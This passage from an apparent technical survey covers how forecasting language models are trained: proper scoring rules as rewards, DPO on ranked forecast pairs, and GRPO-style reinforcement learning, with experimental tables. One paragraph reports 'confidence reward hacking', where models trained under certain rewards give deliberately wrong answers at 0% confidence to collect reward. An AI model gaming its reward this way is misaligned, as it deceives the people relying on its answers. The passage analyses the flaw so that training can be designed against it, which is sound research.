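Here B(a, b) is a constant that makes the weights integrate to 1. If the event happens, the reward is minus the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from p to 1. If it does not, the reward is minus the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to p. Setting a and b to 1 makes the weights constant and the reward half the Brier reward.

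Turtel and colleagues tested two members of the family. Beta(2,8) emphasizes probabilities between roughly 2% and 38%, with its largest weight at 12.5%. Its worst reward is −0.8 when an event happens and −0.2 when it doesn't. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%. The table gives the weights of all five rules, calculated from their formulas. The rules use different scales, so the weights are comparable only within each row.

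| Rule | Weight at 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 1.35 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.67 | 3.44 | 0.28 | under 0.00001 |
| Beta(8,8) | under 0.00001 | 0.002 | 3.14 | 0.002 |

Both the log reward and Beta(2,8) emphasize low probabilities. The log reward is most sensitive very close to 0%, where it separates 1% from 0.1%, while Beta(2,8) is most sensitive around 5% to 25% and barely distinguishes 80% from 95%.

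### Five rules on the same questions

The experiment used 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, generated from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one for each rule, and kept everything else the same. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each of the 200 training steps used 32 questions with eight rollouts per question, for a total of 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set.

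In the test, each model answered every question five times, and the scores cover all 4,825 forecasts.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
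| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Training affected the Brier score far more than the choice between the leading rules did. Training with the Brier reward lowered the score by 0.0213 (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314), while the Brier-trained and log-trained models differed by 0.0005. The models' ranking also depends on how many answers per question the researchers count. With only one, the Beta(2,8) model had the lowest Brier score, at 0.1653, and the log-trained model fell to fourth.

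Beta(8,8) is the exception. The model trained with it improved least on the Brier score and remained almost as badly calibrated as the untrained one. It also did worst of the five trained models when scored by Beta(8,8) itself, with −0.1113 against the Brier-trained model's −0.1078. Its poor performance therefore isn't just a result of judging it by a rule that gives more weight to low probabilities. Beta(8,8) probably trains poorly here because it has almost no slope below 20%, so it gives little guidance on a test where only 28.5% of events happen and does little to raise an early forecast that is wrongly low.

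The Brier-trained model had the best spherical score, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score, even though other models were trained directly on those two rules. So the rule used to judge a forecaster is not necessarily the best one to train it with.

The five-way comparison used one training run per rule, and each run is affected by the random order of the questions and the random sampling of rollouts. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the training for the log and Brier rules, using three random seeds for each.

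| Reward, mean of three runs | Brier score | Range across runs | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1651 | 0.1638–0.1670 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.1635–0.1682 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

The Brier reward lost its small lead in Brier score to the log reward, and its lead in AUC-ROC disappeared. The log reward still produced better calibration, though one of its runs had an ECE of 0.0632, worse than the best Brier run at 0.0589. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer either reward for overall accuracy.

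The settings may also have favoured some rules. Turtel and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, although the rewards differ in scale and each might work best at a different rate. They studied only one base model and one set of questions. Beta(2,8) in particular might do worse on questions that mostly resolve yes.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can make different kinds of errors. Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, who both worked on the five-rule experiment, had published a way to separate these errors with two colleagues in 2021. Their method divides a difference in expected Brier score into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcome. Noise is the variation unrelated to the outcome, such as when a forecast moves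 from 20% to 35% because the model happened to give more weight to a different article.

Nobody can observe these parts directly, so the method assumes that a hidden, normally distributed signal lies behind each forecast and another behind each outcome, and estimates how the two signals relate. The contributions below are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A positive number means that the change in that part improved the score.

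| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the improvement under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so a large part of what they learned was probably that most of these events don't happen. The log and Brier rewards produced nearly the same total improvement, but log training made the forecasts steadier, while Brier training made them more informative.

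This contrast was more reliable than the difference in overall scores. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained models gained 2.5 points from information but lost 2.3 points to noise and 1.2 to bias across the three seeds. The estimated probability that the direction is right exceeds 99.9% for each of these differences, but that estimate depends on the statistical model and on only three runs per rule.

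It is less clear that slopes caused the contrast. The longest responses were about seven times as long as the shortest, so the models used different amounts of computation. In the five-way comparison, the two models with the longest responses, trained on Brier and Beta(8,8), also gained the most information. The Brier reward may have taught better use of evidence, or it may have led to longer reasoning for some other reason and the length helped. Comparing the models at a fixed response length could distinguish these explanations.

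The difference matters in practice because combining several answers reduces noise. Taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A user who can sample several answers per question gets more from an informative but noisy forecaster, while someone who acts on a single answer may prefer the steadier one. Turtel and colleagues also suggest combining models trained with different rules, since the models' errors may partly cancel, but they did not test this.

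### Steadier training with a bounded reward

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that when Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B with each reward, training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. It suggests this is because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, so gradient estimates vary less from batch to batch. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* similarly says the bounded score limits the damage from outliers once training no longer divides rewards by their spread.

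The slope formula supports this explanation. Even when the forecast is honest, the slope varies from one outcome to the next, with a standard deviation of w(p) × √(p(1 − p)). Under the Brier reward this is 1 at 50% and only 0.2 at 1%. Under the log reward it is 2 at 50% and 10 at 1%. A batch of 64 questions might include one event that happened although the model had thought it nearly impossible, and under the log reward that question can outweigh all the others in the batch. On any single question, the log reward's weight multiplies signal and noise equally, so their ratio doesn't change. The problem arises when questions with very unequal weights are added together.

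Mantic's report gives no measurements of the instability. Training with the log reward does not always fail. The three log-trained models in the seed comparison all ended well ahead of the untrained model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used the log reward with forecasts clipped to the same range, and Qwen3-32B's log score on Metaculus questions rose from −0.721 to −0.574. Clipping probably helped in these cases by limiting the penalty from any one surprising outcome.

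### Answers without a readable probability

Sometimes a response ends without a number, or with one that the software cannot read. Scoring rules do not cover this case, so researchers assign a fixed reward. *FutureWorld* uses −1. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* also uses −1 in training, but uses −0.25 in evaluation. In training, −0.25 could reinforce failures. For example, if an event happens, a forecast of 40% receives −0.36, which is lower than the −0.25 an unreadable response would receive.

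The penalty for an unreadable response should depend on the scoring rule. In the five-rule experiment it was 0 for the spherical reward, −1 for the Brier and beta rewards, and −8 for the log reward, whose clipped floor was −6.9. These values ensure that an unreadable response never scores higher than a readable one, but they affect the group average by different amounts. Suppose seven rollouts earn a log reward of −0.5 and the eighth is unreadable. The average drops to −1.44, which puts the seven readable rollouts 0.94 above it, and the update mostly teaches the model to write a number. With typical Brier rewards of −0.17, one unreadable rollout puts the other seven only 0.10 above average. The difference hardly mattered in this experiment, because no trained model left out its forecast more than 0.27% of the time.

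Ye and colleagues add a separate format term to the reward, which is zero for a valid response and negative otherwise. If a model can meet the format rules without forecasting any worse, this term leaves the best forecasts unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the deductions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. That study's optional bonus for the quality of the explanation could change the best forecasts, because a model might give up some accuracy for a better-rated explanation.

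### Rewards for open-ended answers

Free-form questions need a different reward because the model chooses the answer as well as the probability. Chandak and colleagues had to choose such a reward for OpenForecaster8B, the model they trained on OpenForesight. They trained with each of three rewards on the full training set and compared the results on their validation questions from the Guardian.

A reward for accuracy alone gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever probability the model states. Trained this way, the model became more accurate, but its probabilities were so poor that its adapted Brier score was below zero, worse than if it had stated 0% every time. Damani and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions. Rewarding accuracy alone gave an ECE of 0.37, while adding a Brier term lowered it to 0.03 with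 almost the same accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%).

The adapted Brier score alone kept the model's probabilities calibrated but discouraged guessing. The model answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, on about 40% of questions. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states c as its probability, the expected reward is c². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". As a result, training barely reinforces rollouts that look for a plausible name on hard questions.

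Chandak and colleagues then added the accuracy and Brier rewards. The expected reward for an answer given with honest confidence c becomes c + c², so the 10% guess is worth 0.11. The accuracy term does not depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy was higher than with the Brier reward alone, with an equal Brier score.

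The names of these rewards can mislead, because the adapted Brier score already includes one point for a correct answer. It is the same formula as the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, so the sum that Chandak and colleagues use counts accuracy twice. Without any accuracy term, a model could earn the maximum ordinary Brier reward by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

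Damani and colleagues prove that, for a bounded rule, an accuracy term removes this incentive if it is at least as large as the biggest difference between the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at the same stated probability. That difference is 1 for the Brier score and unlimited for the log score. If a correct answer adds 1 point to the log score, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% earns 0, while an honest attempt averages less than 0 unless it has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and they observed it in models trained on ordinary question sets with rewards that allow it.

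The trick does not work on yes-or-no questions, because the question fixes the event in advance and the model cannot swap it for one that is easier to predict. A forecast of 3% is also a complete answer, since it puts 97% on "no", and it earns a high reward if the event does not happen. Chandak and colleagues therefore use the plain Brier reward for their yes-or-no questions.

Adding an accuracy point there would not help much. The model would earn the point for being on the right side of 50%, so moving a forecast from 49% to 51% could gain or lose a whole point on a question that is nearly a coin toss. This scoring puts all the weight at 50%, which is the limit of symmetric Beta weights like Beta(8,8) as they narrow.

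### Which rule to use

For yes-or-no forecasting, the Brier reward is the easiest place to start. It needs no clipping, one surprising outcome cannot dominate a batch, and most studies report the Brier score anyway. It works less well for rare events. Training with it will hardly correct a forecast of 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, because that error lowers the average reward by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the reduction from forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50%.

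Under the log reward, the penalty for the same understatement of a rare event is about two-thirds of the penalty for the error near 50%. The log reward is therefore the better choice when the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, as in forecasts of war or bank failure. It also gave the lowest average calibration error in the repeated runs. Anyone using it should clip the forecasts rather than the reward, with limits well below the smallest probability that matters, and watch for unstable training. Wrongly recorded outcomes also do more harm under the log reward, because its slope for a false "yes" on a 1% forecast is fifty times that of the Brier reward.

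The spherical reward is bounded like the Brier reward, and its model wrote the shortest responses, so it takes less compute to run. However, at least one of the two common rules matched or beat it on accuracy, and at least one did on calibration. Beta(2,8) came close to the log reward in calibration without an unbounded penalty, so it could suit questions where the probabilities mostly lie between 5% and 25%. It would be a poor choice where many events are likely, because it barely distinguishes between high probabilities. There is little reason to use Beta(8,8), even for someone who cares only about probabilities near 50%, because the model trained with the Brier reward scored better under the Beta(8,8) rule than the model trained with that rule.

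## Learning from ranked pairs of the model's own forecasts

Researchers can also use scores in training without making them rewards, either to pick good answers for a model to imitate or to decide which of two answers is better. Two studies from 2024 and early 2025 used these methods. Both methods are simpler to run than reinforcement learning because researchers prepare all the training text beforehand. But both lose information about how large each error was, which can distort the model's probabilities.

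### Imitating forecasts that beat the crowd

People who forecast on websites rarely write down their reasoning, so there is little expert reasoning to copy. Halawi and colleagues had language models write it instead. For each question, they retrieved two sets of news articles, tried four prompts on each set, and gave every prompt to both Claude-2.1 and GPT-4, producing 16 candidate forecasts. They kept a candidate only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's combined forecast on the site that had asked the question. After a further filter, 13,253 of 73,632 candidates remained. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4 to reproduce the reasoning and forecasts in the 6,000 most recent ones, as many as their budget allowed.

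Fine-tuning improved the forecasts modestly. The full system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from GPT-4 without fine-tuning, and had a Brier score of 0.179. It scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 when news articles were also removed, so the articles helped more than fine-tuning did. The crowd scored 0.149.

The filter keeps a forecast only if it is closer to the outcome than the crowd's. On a yes-or-no question, this means it keeps forecasts higher than the crowd's when the event happens and lower when it doesn't. Halawi and colleagues warn that this can make the model overconfident, so they discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and, in the training text, replaced each remaining forecast with the average of that forecast and the crowd's.

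These precautions reduce overconfidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose the crowd's forecast of 70% is correct and the candidate forecasts are spread evenly between 40% and 100%. Those that beat the crowd average 85% when the event happens and 55% when it doesn't. Over many such questions, a model that imitates them will forecast 76% on average without the precautions and 71.5% with both. On the validation questions, however, the full system was slightly underconfident.

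The imitation method needs a crowd forecast for every training question, and it leaves most of the generated text unused. It also gives the model no examples of bad forecasts to avoid. If no candidate forecast beats the crowd on a question, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Two forecasts for each question

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, did without the crowd and made use of the losing forecasts. They worked with two models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and followed these steps:

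1. Take a resolved Polymarket question and retrieve news as of 14 days before it resolved.
2. Have the model reason about the question and state a probability.
3. Run the model again, up to four times, until it states a different probability. Drop the question if the number never changes.
4. Measure the distance |p − y| between each forecast and the outcome, and mark the response with the nearer forecast as preferred.
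5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

For example, if the model forecast 4% in one response and 8% in another, and the event did not happen, the whole response that ended in 4% is preferred. Of 9,800 training questions, 9,427 produced a usable pair.

The paper calls this "self-play" and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Here the term means only that the model learns from its own samples instead of from text that people wrote. There is no game or opponent. Neither response in a pair is a reply to the other, and the researchers generate all the responses before training begins.

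### How DPO learns from a pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for pairs of responses that people had compared, such as two summaries of the same forum post. Call the preferred response w and the other one l. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])

averaged over all pairs. Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training would write the whole response w, given the question and the news, and π₀(w) is the probability that the original model would. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

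The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model from l towards w. It is zero at the start, so σ is 0.5. If w becomes 20% more probable and l 20% less, the bracket rises to 0.41. With β at 0.1, the value Turtel and colleagues used, σ rises only to 0.51. The loss therefore keeps falling until the probabilities have changed by large factors. Pairs that the model orders wrongly have the most influence on each update, and a pair's influence fades once the model clearly favours the right response.

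The formula comes from a reinforcement learning problem in which the model maximizes a reward minus β times a measure of its distance from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × ln(π ÷ π₀) plus a term that is the same for every response to a question.

DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one response beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels in the difference, leaving the loss above. Training therefore needs no separate model to estimate rewards and no new samples. The loss also doesn't depend on how much better the preferred forecast was, so a pair of 4% and 8% counts as much as a pair of 4% and 60%.

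### What the experiment found

The test questions resolved between December 25, 2024 and January 23, 2025, starting ten days after the last training outcome. For comparison, Turtel and colleagues trained a control copy of each model on the same pairs with the preferred response chosen at random. The table gives Brier scores on all 2,300 test questions.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on random rankings | Trained on true rankings |
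|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Both models did significantly better after training on true rankings than their untrained and control versions. The controls trained on the same news and responses but with random rankings, so reading that text cannot explain why the models trained on true rankings beat them. It may explain why Phi-4 improved by 0.007 even with random rankings. The researchers suspect that Phi-4 learned recent facts from the news summaries, since its knowledge cutoff is much earlier than DeepSeek's.

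The control does not show that the models learned to weigh evidence better. The forecast closer to the outcome ranks first in each pair. If most training questions resolved no, the lower forecast usually ranked first, and a model could improve just by lowering all its forecasts. The control used random rankings, which cannot teach this, so it does not rule out this explanation. The paper does not report the base rate. If 27% of the test questions resolved yes, always answering 27% would also have scored 0.197.

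GPT-4o scored 0.196, and neither trained model differed significantly from it. That was a notable result for models of this size in early 2025, but GPT-4o has long since fallen behind the leading models. In the same group's later study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the best reinforcement learning method was more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO baseline.

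### Why the ranking favours extreme forecasts

The trained models improved, but a simple calculation, not in the paper, shows that the ranking rule can favor overconfident forecasts. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% has a worse expected Brier score than the honest forecast of 70% (0.25 against 0.21). But the 90% forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it is preferred in 70% of cases. Its Brier score is better by 0.08 in those cases and worse by 0.32 in the rest, but the ranking ignores the size of these differences.

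Ranking forecasts by squared error produces the same pairs as ranking them by distance from the outcome, because squaring two distances does not change which is larger. Ranking by log score also produces the same pairs. The paper points out that the Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalizing large errors more heavily, but this effect is lost when the score is used only to rank forecasts. If an event has a chance above 50%, the higher of two forecasts ranks first most of the time, even if the two are 70% and 99%. The lower forecast has the same advantage when the chance is below 50%.

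The same problem arises in forecasting contests between people. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that when only the best score wins a prize, forecasters can often improve their chances by exaggerating. The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy. Replacing distance with another such rule would therefore not solve the problem.

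How far could DPO push a model towards the 90% forecast? Suppose training continues until the loss is as low as possible, on many questions like this one that the model cannot tell apart. The loss is lowest when σ matches the share of pairs that the 90% response wins, which is 0.7. This requires β times the change in log odds to equal ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.847. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing the 90% response instead of the 70% one would be multiplied by

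e^(0.847 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 4,800

A model that had given the two answers equally often would almost never give the honest one again.

A short training run has a much smaller effect on the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues made only four or five passes through the pairs, stopping when accuracy levelled off, and trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. The loss also depends on the probability of the whole response, not just the number at the end. Over a response of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), a factor of 4,800 amounts to making each token about 1.7% more probable. Much of the change can therefore be in the wording of the reasoning, with little effect on the probabilities the model states for new questions.

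Early training may even improve the forecasts. At the start every pair has the same weight, so the push towards the higher forecast is proportional to how much more often it wins than loses. That difference is 40 percentage points for an event with a 70% chance and 80 for one with a 90% chance, so the push is strongest where a forecast far from 50% is most justified. If the original model hedges too much, moving its forecasts away from 50% improves the Brier score until they pass the true chances. This could explain how a flawed ranking rule produced better forecasters.

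*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives another reason to expect overconfidence from DPO. The method fits the order of responses instead of how probable each one should be. However, this reason concerns the model's probability of producing a piece of text. A model can be almost certain to write "70%" and still be well calibrated about the event.

### What the test forecasts show

The forecasts did become more extreme. The table gives the share of test questions with very bad and very good Brier scores.

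| Model | Brier score above 0.5 | Brier score below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, random rankings | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, true rankings | 8.5% | 32.8% |
| Phi-4 14B, untrained | 7.3% | 21.0% |
| Phi-4 14B, random rankings | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Phi-4 14B, true rankings | 8.9% | 35.7% |

For DeepSeek, training on true rankings added about 220 very good forecasts and 24 very bad ones. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the good forecasts outweigh the bad ones. The average score supports this, but it does not show whether the model's added confidence was justified.

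The shares allow a rough check of calibration. A Brier score below 0.05 means that the model gave at least 78% to the correct answer. If it gave at least 78% to the wrong answer, its score was above 0.6, so such mistakes are among the 8.5% in the middle column. DeepSeek's confident forecasts were therefore right at least 79% of the time after training, compared with at least 76% before. If the model's average confidence in these forecasts was 90%, these limits would fit either good calibration or considerable overconfidence.

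Calibration data would show whether the models had become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or had mainly corrected a general lean towards yes or no. For the untrained, control and trained versions of each model, the data would need to include the number of forecasts in each range of probabilities and the share of those events that happened. With 230 forecasts near 90%, chance would shift the observed share by only about two percentage points, which is small enough to tell 90% from 80%. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score would then separate the two kinds of improvement.

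Repeating the same measurements after each pass through the training pairs would test the argument about ranking more directly. If it is right, the forecasts should keep moving towards 0% and 100% after the Brier score stops improving. To separate this effect from other causes of overconfidence, researchers could train a second model on the same pairs, adding back the size of each forecast's error.

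### Restoring the size of the error

One way to do this is to multiply each pair's loss by the gap between the two Brier scores. In the example, the 90% forecast scores better 70% of the time, with a gap of 0.08, so its average weight is 0.056. The 70% forecast scores better 30% of the time, with a gap of 0.32, so its average weight is 0.096. The 70% forecast now has the greater weight. This works for any two forecasts because the difference between their average weights equals the difference between their expected Brier scores.

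Keeping only the pairs with large gaps may be simpler, but it would introduce a new bias into forecasts. If researchers dropped every pair with a gap below 0.1, they would drop all the pairs that the 90% forecast in the example won and keep all the pairs it lost. This would happen even if the true chance were 95%, so the model would learn to be too cautious. For image generators, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reported faster progress and better results from training on the pair with the widest gap for each prompt than from training on all pairs.

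Other changes to DPO limit the damage without removing its cause:

- *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) starts from the same complaint, that a preference label does not show how much better the preferred response is, and adds a margin to the loss. If the margin is never negative, it can at most double a pair's weight at the start of training. That is not enough here, because the 90% forecast wins more than twice as often as it loses.
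- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with the squared difference between a fixed target, ½, and β times the bracket. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small simulation in which IPO avoided DPO's overfitting. IPO still favours the 90% forecast, but much less strongly.
- Robust DPO, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes, corrects for preference labels that someone has recorded the wrong way round. For forecasts it would make matters worse. It would treat some of the honest forecast's wins as mistakes, and with an assumed error rate of 10% it would act as if the 90% forecast won 75% of the time.

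Witkowski and colleagues offer a different solution for contests, a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, the first one wins with probability

½ + ½ × (first score − second score)

If forecasts are scored by one minus the Brier score, the 90% forecast would win with probability 0.54 if the event happens and 0.34 if it doesn't. Overall it would win 48% of the time, so the honest forecast would have a slight advantage. Researchers could choose the preferred response this way without changing the DPO loss. They could also avoid the randomness of the draw by training on both orders of each pair, weighted by these probabilities.

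The drawback is that the signal is weak, so the model needs many pairs to learn from a 52% to 48% advantage. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasts can favour the more accurate of two forecasters on a single event more strongly than this without sometimes favouring the less accurate one. The next table applies the formulas to the example, assuming a β of 0.1 and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

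| Method | Change in the odds of answering 90% instead of 70% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | multiplied by about 4,800 |
| IPO | multiplied by about 7 |
| DPO weighted by the Brier gap | divided by about 220 |
| DPO with lottery labels | divided by about 2 |

Researchers could instead rank the model's answers by their distance from a good crowd forecast or market price, where one exists. If the market probability is 70%, an answer of 70% ranks above one of 90%, whatever the outcome. This removes most of the noise, but it makes training depend on human forecasts again, which Turtel and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it teaches the model to match the market, including its mistakes.

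Even with better weights or labels, the model still learns from pairs of forecasts it wrote before training. If it moves from 85% to 97% on some kind of question, the old pairs may contain no forecast that high, and so no evidence of how much the extra confidence hurts its accuracy. Correcting this requires new forecasts from the model during training.

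## Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new forecasts throughout training. Researchers score these forecasts, adjust the model, and have the adjusted model write the next ones.

### The training loop

Most forecasting studies use a version of GRPO. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of resolved questions, each with news from before its forecast date.
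2. Have the current model answer each question several times, usually between 4 and 32, with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. Read off the probability at the end of each rollout.
4. Score it against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. The score is the reward.
5. Subtract the average reward of all rollouts on the same question. The result is the rollout's advantage.
6. Adjust the model's weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

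Suppose four rollouts on one question forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the true chance is 70%. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, which average −0.075. If it doesn't, the rewards are −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, which average −0.575. In either case, each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage |
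|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

When the event happens, training reinforces the 90% forecast most and slightly discourages the correct 70% forecast. Cases where it doesn't happen are rarer, but the correction is much larger. Over many such questions, training therefore reinforces the 70% forecast most and discourages the 90% forecast. DPO, which uses only the order of the forecasts, would have favoured the 90% forecast.

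The expected advantage of a forecast p is V − (p − q)², where q is the true chance and V is the group's average squared distance from q. Here V is 0.015, so training favours forecasts within about 12 points of the true chance, 70%. Training can move forecasts towards the true chance even if no rollout states it exactly. If the four forecasts were 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the 85% forecast would have the highest expected advantage, and later groups would tend to contain lower numbers.

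Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average keeps the direction of the expected update and multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts. The update shrinks because each rollout's own reward is part of the average. With four rollouts it shrinks by a quarter, which a higher learning rate can offset. The subtraction also removes the effect of luck that all the rollouts share. In the example, the average reward is 0.5 lower when the event doesn't happen, and the subtraction cancels that difference. Ordinary GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

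### How the score reaches the reasoning

A simpler statistical model, such as a logistic regression, calculates a probability directly from its inputs. Researchers can fit it by maximum likelihood, calculating how the log score changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to raise it. A language model writes its probability as text, after hundreds of words of reasoning that it chose partly at random. A small change to its weights changes how often it writes each line of reasoning and each number, rather than turning 70% into 70.1% in a given rollout.

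Turtel and colleagues distinguish the training in *Future-as-Label* from likelihood fitting, even though its reward, the log score, has the same form as a likelihood. The outcome affects the reasoning only through the score of the finished rollout. Suppose all four rollouts forecast 40% and the event happens. Likelihood fitting would raise the forecast, but group-based reinforcement learning would leave it unchanged, because the model can learn only from differences between its own answers, and here all four advantages are zero.

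When a program marks mathematics answers as right or wrong, all the answers in a group often get the same reward. Thinking Machines points out that such ties are rare under the Brier score because different probabilities get different rewards, so a group of eight is large enough.

The method also gives every word in a rollout the same advantage, so a bad argument that happens to produce an accurate forecast is reinforced along with the forecast. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it.

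The reward also favours consistent forecasts. Two rollouts at 60% and 80% average a log score of −0.367 if the event happens, while two at 70% average −0.357. Training therefore pushes the rollouts on a question towards each other. As they converge, their advantages shrink and the model has less to learn from.

### Four training methods on the same questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* compared GRPO with three alternatives, using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1: GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation, DPO, and ReMax. ReMax compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group average. The baseline comes from a second model that learns to predict rewards during training.

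The first version of the paper, from May 2025, trained each method on about 10,000 Polymarket questions and tested it on about 3,300 later ones.

| Training method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| ReMax | 0.197 |
| DPO | 0.205 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.206 |
| GRPO | 0.210 |
| Untrained | 0.214 |

ReMax was significantly better than every other method. But neither version of GRPO scored better than DPO, so producing new forecasts during training did not always work better than training on fixed pairs. However, DPO made four passes through its data, while the other methods made one.

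It is unclear why ReMax performed best. The paper credits it with preserving the effect of large errors, but GRPO without normalisation does that too. In theory, a learned baseline should make the updates noisier, because the baseline cannot predict the outcome. If the baseline in the earlier example is −0.225, the average reward over both outcomes, all four rollouts get positive advantages when the event happens and negative ones when it doesn't. Their expected advantages are the same as before, but they vary much more.

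ReMax also used twice GRPO's learning rate, and its formula sums the contributions of all the words in a response, while GRPO's averages them. Either difference could explain the result, so the experiment does not show that a learned baseline is better than a group average.

The researchers then added 100,000 generated questions. ReMax improved only from 0.197 to 0.195, which could be due to chance. GRPO without normalization improved from 0.206 to 0.197, almost closing the gap with ReMax. The larger runs also penalized gibberish and missing explanations, so the extra questions may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the choice between these two methods seems to matter less with more data.

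In the final version of the paper, from late 2025, the average of seven ReMax forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 test questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, and o1, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, scored 0.202. Averaging accounts for part of the improvement. In the first version of the paper, using seven forecasts instead of one lowered the score from 0.195 to 0.193.

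### Results with larger models

In *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions, with the log score as the reward. Training made one pass through the data, in 160 steps of 32 questions each. They fixed the procedure in advance and did not use held-out results to decide when to stop. They tested the model on 500 generated questions and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

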